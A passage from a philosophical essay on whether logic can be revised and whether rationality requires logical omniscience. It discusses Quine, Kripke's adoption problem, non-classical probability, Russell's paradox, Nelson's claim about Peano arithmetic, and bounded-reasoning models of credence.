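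Boghossian and Wright also think the comparison between logic and geometry fails. A geometer can study Euclid's lines and points as pure mathematics, and a physicist can then ask whether they fit physical space. Logic seems to have no such split between pure and applied versions. People also use logic to reason about situations in which the laws of physics are different, and it is hard to see how a rule's success in actual physics could support using it there.

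Putnam later gave up quantum logic, but well before that he had set a limit to revision. In *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth* (1978), he argued that it could never be rational to reject the principle that not every statement is both true and false. This principle is much weaker than the law of non-contradiction, which rules out even one true contradiction. The logician Graham Priest, who thinks that "this sentence is false" is both true and false, can still accept it. Someone who rejected Putnam's principle would accept every possible report of every experiment, along with its denial. They could never learn anything from an experiment, so no experiment could give them a reason to reject the principle.

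### Can an argument overturn the rules it uses?

The philosopher Jerrold Katz thought Quine's position undermined itself. In *Realistic Rationalism* (1998), he argued that Quine's method for revising beliefs has its own principles, including avoiding contradictions, preferring simple theories and treating every statement as open to revision. Every argument for revising a belief uses these principles as premises, so an argument for giving one of them up would have to assume the same principle it rejects, and no such argument can be sound. Katz concluded that these principles can't be revised, which contradicts Quine's claim that every statement can be.

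One can answer that people often discredit a premise by showing that a set of beliefs containing it leads to its denial, so the beliefs can't all be true. This answer seems fair in the case of simplicity, since physicists might find that simple theories had a poor record. It doesn't work against the law of non-contradiction, because "they can't all be true" applies that law. Quine doesn't contradict himself by saying that his claim about revision is itself open to revision, since a statement that people could one day reject may still be true.

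Boghossian and Wright make a similar argument about rules. Suppose a physicist uses a rule R to derive a prediction, the prediction fails, and she suspects R instead of the physics. Her suspicion makes sense only if the theory and R yield the prediction, and she has to establish that by reasoning. If this reasoning also depends on R, then the more she doubts R, the less reason she has to think there is a problem.

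The philosopher Joshua Schechter suggested that the physicist might reason about R as a court could reason about a witness who says under oath "I am unreliable". The court can conclude that he is unreliable without trusting him. If he is reliable, what he says is true, so he is unreliable either way. Boghossian and Wright reply that the failed prediction also depends on many claims about physics. If R is sound, the fault lies in one of those claims, so assuming that R is sound doesn't lead to the conclusion that it is unsound.

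The difficulty disappears if the physicist can show that the prediction follows without using R. She can use the method of older logic textbooks, which state most of logic as axioms and keep very few rules. For example, one rule lets us infer C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C". A textbook can replace this rule with the axiom that if those three statements are true, so is C. The axiom is a premise, so she can list it with the physics and give it a credence below 1.

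But to use any such axiom, she has to substitute particular statements for A, B and C and then apply modus ponens to the result. These two rules can't also become premises, for the reason Carroll gave. The substitution is much like universal instantiation, the rule that leads from "all ravens are black" to "if this is a raven, it is black".

A person could try to restrict modus ponens and instantiation instead of dropping them. When students first meet some apparent counterexamples to modus ponens, they often suggest that it is safe only if A is not a conditional, so that "B" would follow from "A", "if A then B" and "A is not a conditional". Anyone who follows this new rule still applies it to every case that meets its conditions and treats it as having no exceptions. So Boghossian and Wright conclude that people can adjust the two rules but can't coherently abandon them.

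They add that this does not settle how anyone knows that the two rules are sound. The argument is about what a reasoner can justify, so it also does not rule out a reasoner losing a rule in some other way. For example, a programmer could delete a program's instruction for modus ponens without giving the program any argument.

### Can someone start to follow a rule by accepting it?

In lectures in 1974, Kripke asked whether someone could adopt a rule of logic by accepting it as a hypothesis, as Quine's picture suggests. He imagined a man who believes that all ravens are black but can't infer that a raven locked in a dark room is black. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and the man believes him. He agrees that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is one of its instances. But he still doesn't see why he has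 to accept that this raven is black. To apply Kripke's principle to ravens, he would have to infer an instance from a universal statement, which he can't do.

The philosopher Romina Padró named this the adoption problem. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, she defines adopting a logical principle as accepting it and then, because of that acceptance, beginning to infer in accordance with it. As Hlobil (2025) puts the problem, adopting a basic rule is "either unnecessary or impossible", because people who already infer by the rule have no need to adopt it and other people are unable to. Kripke thought that Quine's objection to Carnap therefore applied equally to Quine. If logical laws are hypotheses, people need some logic to derive anything from them.

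This argument assumes that people follow a rule by inferring what to do from a statement of it. Chess beginners sometimes do this when they want to castle. They check that neither the king nor the rook has moved, that the squares between them are empty, and so on, and then infer that castling is allowed. But Boghossian and Wright point out that if every inference required an earlier inference of this kind, nobody could make any. Some rules must guide people more directly. A tennis player may decide to run to the net after a first serve and stay back after a second, and then do so throughout the match without inferring anything. They also see no reason why someone must be able to use a rule before accepting a statement of it, if the ability could arise at the same time.

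They think a different problem remains. A man called Harry has some grasp of the word "all". He can look at a tray and judge correctly that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he never infers anything about a particular biscuit from a statement about all of them. A teacher tells him that from all statements of the form "all Fs are G", he may infer that a particular F is G. Because the rule itself uses "all", Harry learns nothing he can apply if he still understands the word as he did before, and if he understands it as other people do, he was already committed to the rule. The same problem arises with "if", "and", "not" and "or", unless one can define them using words the learner has already mastered.

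Other rules are easy to adopt. Cohnitz and Nicolai imagine someone who has never inferred "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". A teacher tells them that if a description fits a particular thing, there is something that it fits. The learner applies this principle to the paper and draws the conclusion. Doing so requires modus ponens and the ability to apply a general principle to a case, but it doesn't require already having the new rule. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that people who already have a logic nearly always have these basic skills, and conclude that the adoption problem doesn't threaten the revisions that logicians seriously discuss.

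This seems right, because most of those revisions remove a principle. A mathematician who gives up excluded middle has no new rule to learn, and she can still use modus ponens and instantiation to work out what she can no longer prove. Removal becomes a problem only if it extends to modus ponens or instantiation. Suppose Harry, now a competent adult, decides that if he stops using modus ponens, his theories will run into fewer difficulties. He has to use modus ponens to act on this thought.

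No child could acquire modus ponens as part of a first logic by reading a statement of it, and no program could acquire its first instruction by storing a sentence. But people learn many skills without first accepting a statement. Devitt and Roberts defend Quine in *Changing Our Logic* (2023), and Cohnitz and Nicolai describe Devitt and Roberts's reply as distinguishing knowing a principle from knowing how to infer. Training may teach someone to infer by a rule even if accepting the principle doesn't. Priest similarly says that people who change their logic can practise the new one until they reason in it. Kripke's man with the raven might learn from a few hundred examples. He would then have the rule, but he wouldn't have adopted it in Padró's sense, and the training wouldn't have given him a reason to think the rule correct.

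### Can a credence express doubt about logic?

The axioms of probability assume a logic, normally the classical one, so a coherent agent can't doubt that logic's truths. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's view that nothing deserves a credence of 1, the commenter Paul Gowder offered the law of non-contradiction as a counterexample. He thought it safer than 2 + 2 = 4, since people can reason without arithmetic, though not very well, while anyone who accepts a contradiction can prove anything. Yudkowsky asked whether he would stand by the law even if every mathematician on Earth laughed at it and offered to explain the truth to him. Gowder said he would be entitled to sneer and walk away. He added that because a contradiction entails every sentence, it also entails the law of non-contradiction.

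Yudkowsky answered that, given a true contradiction, he would think it very likely that logic was paraconsistent, meaning that contradictions don't entail everything. This prediction is sensible, but standard probability theory can't express it, because it doesn't define credences conditional on a statement with credence 0. He could condition on an ordinary event instead, such as all the world's mathematicians telling him that a contradiction is true. A coherent agent can give that event any credence, and it can also give a credence of 0.1 to the sentence "the right logic is paraconsistent", if it treats this as a claim like any other. But its credence in "P and not-P" will still be exactly 0, so it would bet as if it had no doubts about classical logic, even though it would say that it had some.

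To express the doubt, an agent needs a different version of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several that logicians have built on non-classical logics since the early 1980s. Brian Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003) defends one for intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not-A" is not a general law because asserting it requires a way to prove or refute A. His axioms are close to the usual ones:

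- Intuitionistic logical truths have probability 1, and contradictions have probability 0.
- If A entails B in intuitionistic logic, P(A) ≤ P(B).
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Let A be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.1 in not-A. Its credence in "A or not-A" is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.7. Classical probability forbids this. Weatherson defends such credences with a version of the Dutch book argument in which a bookmaker pays out only when somebody knows the answer. If nobody ever proves or refutes the conjecture, neither a bet on A nor a bet on not-A pays anything, so the agent can reasonably pay only 70 cents for a pair of $1 bets.

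The agent has credence 0.7 in "A or not-A", which is a real doubt about a logical law, whereas giving every tautology credence 0.99 only changes the scale. The agent still has credence 1 in "not both A and not-A", because that is also a law of intuitionistic logic. It is now certain only of the smaller set of laws that classical and intuitionistic logic share.

The same happens if the agent is unsure which logic is right. Suppose it gives classical logic a weight of 0.9 and intuitionistic logic a weight of 0.1, and averages the credences it would have under each. If its credence in "A or not-A" would be 1 under classical logic and 0.7 under intuitionistic logic, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. Every intuitionistic law is also a classical law, so the agent's credence in each intuitionistic law is still 1.

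The philosopher J. R. G. Williams has described a more general method, which builds on a theorem by the logician Jeff Paris. One lists the ways in which a logic lets statements take truth values, gives these cases weights that add up to 1, and takes the credence in a statement to be its average truth value. Suppose a logic allows the value ½ as well as 0 and 1. Let "not" turn a value v into 1 − v, let "or" take the higher of two values, and let "and" take the lower. If A says that some soup is hot, the value ½ could represent lukewarm soup:

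| Value of A | Weight | Not-A | A or not-A | A and not-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.3 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The credence in A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.75, and the credence in "A and not-A" is 0.3 × ½ = 0.15. In classical probability, an agent with a credence of 0.15 in a contradiction would also need a credence of at least 0.15 in "I shall win a billion dollars". The agent doesn't need that here if one statement entails another only when the truth value never drops from the first to the second, because the contradiction can have the value ½ when the statement about the money has the value 0.

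So a credence can express doubt about non-contradiction, a doubt that Gowder thought impossible to take seriously. But the agent still has to be certain of everything that the new logic counts as an entailment. For example, "A" entails "A or B" in this logic, so the credence in "A or B" can't be lower than the credence in "A". The agent also needs ordinary arithmetic to multiply and add the weights. Gowder said that if he had evidence for a contradiction, the rules of rationality might have changed so much that he would no longer have any reason to update in the usual way. This is a fair worry, because even an agent that puts another logic in the calculation has to follow some rules to do the calculation.

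### Frege's contradiction

Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. In June 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction that followed from one of them, Basic Law V. Under this law, the class of Fs and the class of Gs are the same exactly when every F is a G and every G is an F. In Frege's system, this implies that every description has a class of things that fit it. Russell took the description "class that is not a member of itself". The class of cats fits it because that class is not a cat. If R is the class of everything that fits the description, then R is a member of itself exactly if it isn't.

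Frege replied to Russell within a week that the paradox had shaken the ground on which he meant to build arithmetic. The second volume of his book was already with the printer, so he added an appendix. In it, he considered whether excluded middle might fail for classes, which would have been a change in logic, but decided against it. He blamed Law V instead and replaced it with a weaker version. Logicians later showed that the weaker version also leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects.

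Throughout this, Frege relied on the rules of inference that Russell had used to derive the contradiction, since without them he would have had no reason to think anything was wrong. He also kept ordinary arithmetic. The rules of his system allowed him to prove from the contradiction that 2 + 2 = 5, but neither he nor Russell took this as a reason to believe it. Law V had gone from an axiom to a known falsehood, yet people were almost as confident as before that 2 + 2 = 4, because they had good reasons to believe it that didn't depend on Law V.

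Much of Frege's own derivation survived too. In the 1980s, Crispin Wright argued that Frege needed Law V only to derive the principle that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when one can pair the Fs with the Gs and have none left over. Together with Frege's other laws, this principle yields the axioms of PA. Logicians have shown that the principle is consistent if a standard system of arithmetic stronger than PA is consistent.

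Frege believed that the laws of logic were unchangeable, and he counted Law V among them, though he admitted in 1893 that it was the law people were most likely to dispute. Cromwell's rule, with its usual exception for logical truths, would have allowed him to give Law V a credence of 1, which conditionalisation could never have lowered. Boghossian and Wright point out that a paradox is no evidence for Quine's view, since Russell found the contradiction in Law V by reasoning alone. But Russell's paradox does illustrate Quine's remark that we have a choice about what to revise. Most mathematicians restricted the axioms about classes. Some later logicians, including Priest, kept a principle like Frege's and changed the logic so that the contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

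### Nelson's claim about Peano arithmetic

In September 2011, the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. He had doubted the induction axioms for decades because he thought they relied on the unjustified assumption of a completed series of numbers. He even doubted that raising one number to the power of another always gives a number. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found a mistake in the proof. Nelson had used a series of restricted theories and treated a numerical limit as the same for all of them, although it could differ from one to the next. He agreed and withdrew his claim within a week of the announcement.

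The three men disagreed about PA but used the same logic and standards for checking a proof, which is why an objection could settle the matter so quickly. Nelson also accepted a weaker arithmetic without induction. It includes the two axioms for addition, so the one-line proof that 2 + 2 = 4 would have survived even if he had been right about PA.

Suppose a mathematician had assigned a probability of one in a million to PA being inconsistent, and thought an announcement like Nelson's 1,000 times more likely if PA was inconsistent than if it was consistent. Her credence that PA was inconsistent would have risen to about one in a thousand when she read the announcement, and fallen again when Nelson withdrew his claim. Probabilism forbids these seemingly reasonable changes. If PA were inconsistent, the negation of the conjunction of some finite set of its axioms would be a logical truth, and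 a coherent agent would have been certain of it all along.

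## Does rationality demand logical omniscience of a limited thinker?

The mathematician who changed her mind twice about PA broke the rules of probabilism, but it is hard to say what she should have done instead. According to Dogramaci, the most common defence of probabilism is that it describes an ideally rational person. On this view, she fell short of the ideal, as everyone does, and nobody should blame her for it.

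### The bear cub and the chess player

David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004) defended the view that rationality requires logical omniscience. Critics, including Hacking, had objected that if rationality requires people to know all of logic, it might as well require them to know everything else. Garber thought that not knowing the smallest prime above a million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

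Christensen replied with an example. Kelly and Cherry are both confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she herself is near one, while Cherry has no such belief about Kelly. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry merely lacks information, but Kelly has made a serious mistake in reasoning. Christensen thinks that someone who avoided every mistake of this sort would, in the limit, be logically omniscient. Logic supports him, because a proof system for first-order logic can reach every consequence by steps as simple as the one Kelly missed. If a rational person has to take every simple step, she has to accept every consequence.

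He also compared reasoning with chess. Garry Kasparov is a superb player, but he doesn't play ideal chess, and people easily understand the sense in which he falls short. In the same way, people can fall short of ideal rationality without being bad at reasoning.

Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, because the logical facts themselves provide it. He also assumed that rationality requires people to believe whatever they have enough justification for. It follows that an ideally rational person believes every logical truth. Ordinary people have the same justification, but for many theorems they can't form a belief that is properly based on it.

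Dogramaci distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". The first is simplified. A physicist may ignore friction to make a calculation easier, and an epistemologist may likewise ignore limits of memory and speed. But a simplified theory's convenience is no reason to believe its absurd consequences. The second meaning is perfect, so an ideally rational person obeys every norm of rationality. Smithies explicitly uses the word in this sense, and Dogramaci takes Christensen to do the same. But Dogramaci denies that "calculate faster" is a norm of rationality, so he thinks obeying it perfectly would make someone ideally fast but not ideally rational.

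Dogramaci thinks that Christensen and Smithies generalise too quickly from Kelly's case. In place of omniscience, he adopts a proposal from Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986). Harman pointed out that people shouldn't clutter their minds with useless conclusions. Someone who believes that birds fly could infer that either birds fly or the moon is cheese, but has no reason to bother. On Dogramaci's reading of Harman, a person must believe a consequence of what they know only if they are, or ought to be, interested in it, and it either follows by a simple step or is something they recognise as a consequence. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the step is simple, so she has no excuse for not taking it. People may believe Smithies's logical truths but mostly don't have to. The chess comparison fails for a similar reason, since a believer can leave a question alone,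 whereas a chess player must move on every turn.

Under this proposal, simple steps don't add up to omniscience. If B follows from A in a simple step, and C follows from B in another, a person who knows only A has to accept B if B interests them. They don't have to accept C until they know B.

But the point about clutter doesn't help someone who already has an opinion. A defender of probabilism can let people lack credences in most sentences, as de Finetti's version of Bayesianism showed. However, if a mathematician in 1990 was 90% confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, probabilism counts that as the wrong credence if the theorem follows from axioms she was certain of. Dogramaci answers that she couldn't have known the theorem without a proof. That seems right, since someone missing several years of difficult mathematics is more like Cherry than like Kelly.

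### A correct proof and a cup of coffee

One can admit that nobody is perfectly coherent and still think that people should get as close as they can. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, compares coherence to the efficiency of cars, which is never perfect but is better the closer it gets. He also holds that people can be irrational even when they could not have done better. We call a paranoid schizophrenic irrational without meaning that he is able to stop. But Christensen had come to think that coherence has a worse problem than being unattainable.

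Suppose a logician proves a fairly complex theorem, T, and checks the proof several times. She still shouldn't bet her house against a nickel that it is right. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in six million, and she has made too many mistakes in her chequebook to claim that. Let M be the statement that T is false and she came to believe it through a mistake in her thinking. If she gives M a credence of 0.001, she can give T at most 0.999, because M entails that T is false. But coherence requires her to give T a credence of 1, because T is a theorem. She may be able to do that, but it would seem to make her less rational.

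She might object that a proof of T is also a proof that M is false, so she should be certain of T and dismiss M. Christensen supposes that she wrote the proof after having coffee with a friend. A trusted colleague then tells her that the friend has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes errors of reasoning in 99% of people, who notice nothing except sweaty palms, and her palms are sweaty. In fact she is among the 1% who are immune, and her proof is correct. The objection applies equally here, but it would clearly be irrational for her to ignore the colleague. Christensen concludes that the objection also fails in the ordinary case, which differs only in that her reason for doubt is weaker.

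The problem would remain even for a reasoner who never made a mistake, unless it could be certain of that. Suppose such a reasoner has only moderate confidence in its own logic, but is certain of each of 10,000 theorems it has proved. It would have to conclude that it had been right 10,000 times in a row, which would take extraordinary luck for a reasoner of moderate ability. It couldn't use this record to become more confident in its ability, because it has used only that ability to check the theorems. Similarly, a driver who checked her fuel gauge only against its own readings would always find it accurate. By contrast, as Schwarz points out, someone whose proofs all lead to conclusions they already knew on other grounds has good evidence of being reliable.

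Christensen traces the problem to three ideals that are each attractive:

- Credences should be coherent.
- Beliefs about matters of fact, including one's own reliability, should fit the evidence.
- Confidence in a conclusion should reflect one's view of the reasoning behind it.

The logician has evidence that she may be unreliable, so she can't satisfy all three. Christensen still counts coherence as an ideal, just as simplicity is an ideal in science even though scientists have to balance it against fit with the data. But he sees no formal way to strike the balance. If the logician began with a coherent credence of 1 in T, conditionalising on the colleague's warning would leave it at 1. This conflict between ideals weakens the comparison with cars, because moving closer to coherence can make a person's beliefs worse overall.

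In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum is stricter about one kind of mistake, false beliefs about what rationality requires. He starts from the widely held view that it is irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose rationality requires an attitude A but also permits the belief that A is forbidden. Someone with that belief either lacks A, which rationality requires, or has A while believing it is forbidden, which is irrational. Titelbaum concludes that rationality never permits that belief. With further argument, he extends this to all such false beliefs, as long as the truth can be discovered by reasoning alone. On this view, a logic teacher's word can't make it rational to believe that contradictory beliefs are acceptable, however good the teacher's reputation.

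Titelbaum argues that the rules for responding to evidence must contain an exception for falsehoods about rationality, even when the misleading evidence for them is strong. Suppose the rule is that people should believe whatever a reliable source tells them, and a reliable source tells someone that it is irrational to believe what sources say. Following the rule would lead that person to hold a belief that, if true, is itself irrational.

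This doesn't settle what the logician should think about T, because Titelbaum's thesis is about beliefs concerning what rationality requires, and T may be about something else. If the colleague's warning lowers the credence she ought to have in T, the thesis adds only that she mustn't be wrong about that. Titelbaum mentions but doesn't defend a stronger view, that no empirical evidence can outweigh the justification for any truth that reasoning alone can establish. His starting point is also open to dispute. Christensen, in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, holds that there are good reasons to doubt principles that forbid people to have beliefs they think irrational.

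### Being certain only of the logic one knows

If rationality doesn't demand omniscience, probabilism needs a weaker set of rules. Hacking proposed one in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). Under his rules, an agent needs credence 1 in a logical truth only if it knows the sentence is a logical truth. Its credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of its credences in A and B only if it knows that A and B exclude each other. Hacking called a statement personally possible for an agent when the agent doesn't know it to be false.

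Under these rules, Savage's bettor can have credence 0.5 in each answer about the digit of π. The bettor doesn't know that arithmetic contradicts "the digit is odd", so the rules don't require a credence of 0.5 in winning a billion dollars.

Hacking deliberately didn't require agents to know even the simplest consequences of what they know. Skipper and Bjerring report in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that he thought such conditions "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that Hacking's rules therefore permit any incoherence, however obvious, in someone who hasn't noticed it.

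Hacking had tried to block this by arguing that an agent is not at fault for losing money to a bookie who knows all of logic, but is at fault for losing it to one who knows no more logic than the agent does. Eells answered that the second bookie would miss the same incoherence the agent missed, and so couldn't exploit it.

### Entailment as something to find out

Garber's repair, published in 1983, was meant for a problem that Clark Glymour had raised three years earlier. In 1915, astronomers were already certain of the advance of Mercury's perihelion. If E is the advance and H is general relativity, then P(E) = 1, and

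P(H given E) = P(H and E)/P(E) = P(H).

The problem of old evidence is that E couldn't raise anyone's credence in H, although physicists regarded E as some of the best evidence for H.

Garber answers that Einstein learned something other than E, namely that H entails E. Garber treats "H entails E" as a single sentence with no internal structure, like "it is raining", so a coherent agent can doubt it. Suppose a physicist begins with credence 0.2 in H and knows that H entails a definite figure for the advance, but hasn't worked it out. If H is true, the figure must match the one astronomers observed. If H is false, she thinks there is one chance in four that it will match anyway. Her credence in a match is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. When she finishes the calculation and finds a match, her credence in H rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

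The agent in this model has a limited language of sentences that bear on the problem at hand. But it can join them with "and", "or" and "not", and it must be certain of every truth-functional tautology that results. Eells objected that some of these will always be too complicated for anyone to recognise. With 300 basic sentences, no one could complete the truth table. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss consequences even in languages they know well, because they run out of time and memory, so a small language is the wrong explanation of human ignorance.

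Even this partial relief has drawbacks. Someone who is only 90% sure that "everyone is mortal" entails "Socrates is mortal" can have credence 0.95 in the first and 0.85 in the second. Titelbaum uses a similar case to argue that a theory can't drop certainty in logical truths without also dropping some of its rules about inference. In such a model, learning that Socrates is mortal may also no longer support the claim that everyone is.

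Garber's method also doesn't solve the problem of the drugged coffee. Christensen sees no reason why the drug would affect proofs involving "all" and "some" but not reasoning with truth tables. If the logician's credence in T instead depended on how often sentences turn out true when a person in her state seems to have proved them, it would make no difference whether her proof was correct. Two people with equally good reasons to trust themselves would be equally rational even if one reasoned flawlessly and the other blundered to the same conclusion. Christensen thinks the one who reasoned flawlessly is more rational.

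### Possible by whose standards?

J. R. G. Williams proposed a more radical change, which he called doxastic probabilism. Sentences such as "this sentence is false" have led some philosophers to reject particular cases of "A or not-A", while others keep them all. Someone undecided between these views should be able to have a middling credence in the disputed cases. Williams therefore replaced the logical possibilities in the axioms with what the agent considers possible, so the agent must have credence 1 in whatever it thinks must be true.

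Dogramaci objects that nobody could break this rule. Suppose a student is certain that he is thinking but isn't certain that he exists. He can say that, for him, it might be that he doesn't exist. Or suppose someone gives a 50% chance to rain and 50% to snow, rules out both together, and gives 75% to one or the other. We can always redescribe her as thinking that it might rain and snow together, which makes her credences consistent. If every apparent violation shows only that the agent recognises more possibilities than we thought, the theory requires nothing.

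Williams has suggested ways to limit the possibilities. For example, the logic an agent accepts could settle what is possible for it, even when the agent says something else. But an agent that accepted classical logic and was confident of PA would again have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, assuming the theorem follows from PA. Dogramaci and Williams agree that this brings back the original problem.

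Dogramaci prefers to repair Hacking's rules. He replaces what an agent knows with what it is in a position to know, so that Kelly can't escape the rules by refusing to think. He also applies the rules only to statements the agent has considered or ought to have considered. He then adds rules about reasoning. If a detective can know that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed the murder, she must use that knowledge to make her credences in the butler's guilt and the maid's guilt add up to 1. If someone is considering a theorem along with a proof by which they can know it, they must adopt a credence of 1 in the theorem because of the proof.

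This last rule conflicts with Christensen's argument. The news about Jocko's coffee might take away the logician's knowledge of T, and then the rule would no longer apply. But a few old slips in a chequebook surely don't stop her from knowing a theorem she has checked several times. In that case, Dogramaci's rule requires the certainty that Christensen thinks irrational. Dogramaci accepts such certainties. For example, he gives credence 1 to having hands. He doesn't define "simple" consequences, beyond suggesting a list of familiar rules such as modus ponens.

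### Counting the steps

Skipper and Bjerring point out that requiring agents to accept only the claims that follow by obvious steps would still require logical omniscience. The reason, which also underlies the bear-cub argument, is that a set of beliefs containing the result of every obvious step contains every consequence. They therefore put logical conditions on what an agent can come to believe by reasoning, and none on what it believes at a given time.

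They measure an agent's resources by n, the number of inference steps it can perform. A set of premises n-entails a conclusion if one can derive the conclusion from them in at most n steps, using a chosen list of rules. The agent spreads its credence over scenarios, which may be incomplete or contradictory. One can think of most of these scenarios as lists of sentences, and the agent's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the lists that contain it. Reasoning adds sentences to a list but does not change the list's probability.

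Suppose the only rule is modus ponens, and all the lists contain "if it rained, the match is off" and "if the match is off, the pub is full". An agent considers three:

| List | Probability | Other sentences at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | it rained | adds "the match is off" | adds "the pub is full" |
| 2 | 0.3 | it did not rain | adds nothing | adds nothing |
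| 3 | 0.1 | it rained; the pub is not full | adds "the match is off" | adds "the pub is full" |

The agent starts with credence 0.7 in rain. Its credence in "the match is off" is 0 because no list contains that sentence yet. One step of reasoning can raise that credence to 0.7. Raising its credence in "the pub is full" from 0 to 0.7 takes two steps, so an agent that can take only one stays at 0.

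This illustrates Skipper and Bjerring's main theorem. If A n-entails B and the agent's credence in A is x, then n steps of reasoning can bring its credence in B to at least x. The proof is to add B to every list that contains A. The agent can likewise become certain of any sentence provable from no premises in n steps, by adding it to every list. The usual rule about consequences therefore becomes a rule about what the agent can reach. With unlimited steps and a complete set of rules, it covers all of classical logic.

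Conditional credences need a new definition, because a list may contain A and B without containing "A and B". Skipper and Bjerring define the credence in A given B as the probability of the lists that contain both sentences divided by the probability of those that contain B. After one step, the credence in "the match is off" given "it rained" can be 0.7/0.7 = 1.

List 3 shows a gap in the construction. After two steps, it contains both the sentence that the pub is full and its negation. A sensible person who noticed this would discard the list and scale up the probabilities of the other two, which would lower the credence in rain from 0.7 to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Skipper and Bjerring's agent can only add sentences, so the contradictory list keeps its probability of 0.1.

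Francesco Berto and Mark Jago raised a different worry, that the framework describes what an agent can infer but not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if nobody ought to do what they can't do, the limit at least shows which inferences an agent isn't to blame for missing. They don't think a formal theory should go further, because an agent that drew every conclusion within its reach would fill its mind with trivialities, as Harman warned. This is a fair reply about trivialities, but it also means that nothing in the framework counts against Kelly if she fails to infer that she is in danger, which would take her one or two steps. To count that failure against her, the framework would need something like Dogramaci's rule about interest.

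Counting steps also treats every step as equally hard. In the doctoral dissertation *The problem of logical omniscience*, Estrup (2025) outlines a logical framework that models how much computation an agent's inferences require as it carries out a task using a strategy it has chosen. Estrup argues that logic and epistemology aren't enough to find out which consequences are accessible to someone, and also draws on the theory of computation and the study of language and mind.

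### Do the arguments for coherence still apply?

Besides the Dutch book, the most popular argument for probabilism appeals to accuracy. One common measure penalises each credence by the square of its distance from the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that a digit of π is odd and 0.6 that it is even. Whichever is true, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be penalised 0.5 either way, so they are certain to be more accurate.

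If the digit is even, credences of 0 in "odd" and 1 in "even" have no penalty, so a defender of omniscience can say these are the credences to have. Dogramaci replies that accuracy isn't the same as rationality. Everyone already knew that a logically omniscient person would have more accurate beliefs about logic, but it doesn't follow that someone with no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is irrational to doubt it.

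Richard Pettigrew's *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021) builds on Hacking's idea and applies both arguments to the possibilities that an agent hasn't ruled out. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit hasn't ruled out that it's odd. Credences of 0 and 1 would then have a penalty of 2 if they're wrong and 0 if they're right, so they aren't certain to do better than 0.5 and 0.5, and the argument gives no reason to switch. But it still counts against 0.6 and 0.6 if the person knows that exactly one answer is right. So does the betting argument, because someone with those credences would pay $60 for each of two $100 bets, only one of which can pay.

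This answers Dogramaci's objection for such cases, because the person can see that the alternative is better without first learning the digit. It does not answer Eells's objection. Someone who hadn't noticed that a digit can't be both odd and even would still count that as a possibility, and the arguments would allow 0.6 for each. To deal with this, Pettigrew adds an account of when ignorance of logic is itself irrational. He still thinks logical omniscience is the right requirement for an agent with no limits on memory or computation.

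### Ideal rules or rules for the limited?

Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a recent dispute about whether philosophers should study such an unlimited agent at all. Jennifer Carr, who defended ideal theory in 2022, objects that theories for limited thinkers excuse some limitations and not others. Under these theories, a person with a slow or forgetful mind usually isn't irrational for failing to take in a million data points. But the theories make no such allowance for implicit bias, delusional reasoning or mistaking a correlation for a cause, though people can't simply decide to be free of these either. Carr thinks that only convention determines which limitations are excused, and that a theory of rationality shouldn't rest on convention.

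David Thorstad replied in 2024 that one can draw the line at an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the facts about its abilities that don't change over time. The architecture includes the capacity of a person's working memory but not its current contents. He accepts that what is rational then varies between agents, depending on what each can do and how much effort it takes. On his view, two people with the same evidence could be right to have different credences in a theorem if only one could follow the proof.

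Thorstad's test clearly excuses the limits of working memory, but it is less clear how it applies to bias. If some biases turned out to be as permanent as those limits, the test would seem to excuse them too. On the other side, Lopez-Wild objects that everyone is irrational under ideal theory, and that the theory doesn't distinguish a careful planner from someone who plans by horoscope. Christensen's comparison with cars partly answers this objection, since the careful planner may be much closer to the ideal.

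Lopez-Wild proposes a middle position whose only assumed limit is that an agent can't do anything a Turing machine can't do. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. The same limit applies to a person, a laptop and a dog, so the theory doesn't need a different standard for each. Lopez-Wild concludes that no real agent has to follow a rule that no agent with this limit can follow.

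Lopez-Wild's main result is about infinite lotteries. De Finetti thought that a rational person could imagine a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, in which each ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win. This breaks countable additivity, the rule that probabilities must add up even over an infinite list of exclusive possibilities, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1. Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute probabilities that add up over finite lists but not over infinite ones, at least when one can build all the statements from a countable stock.

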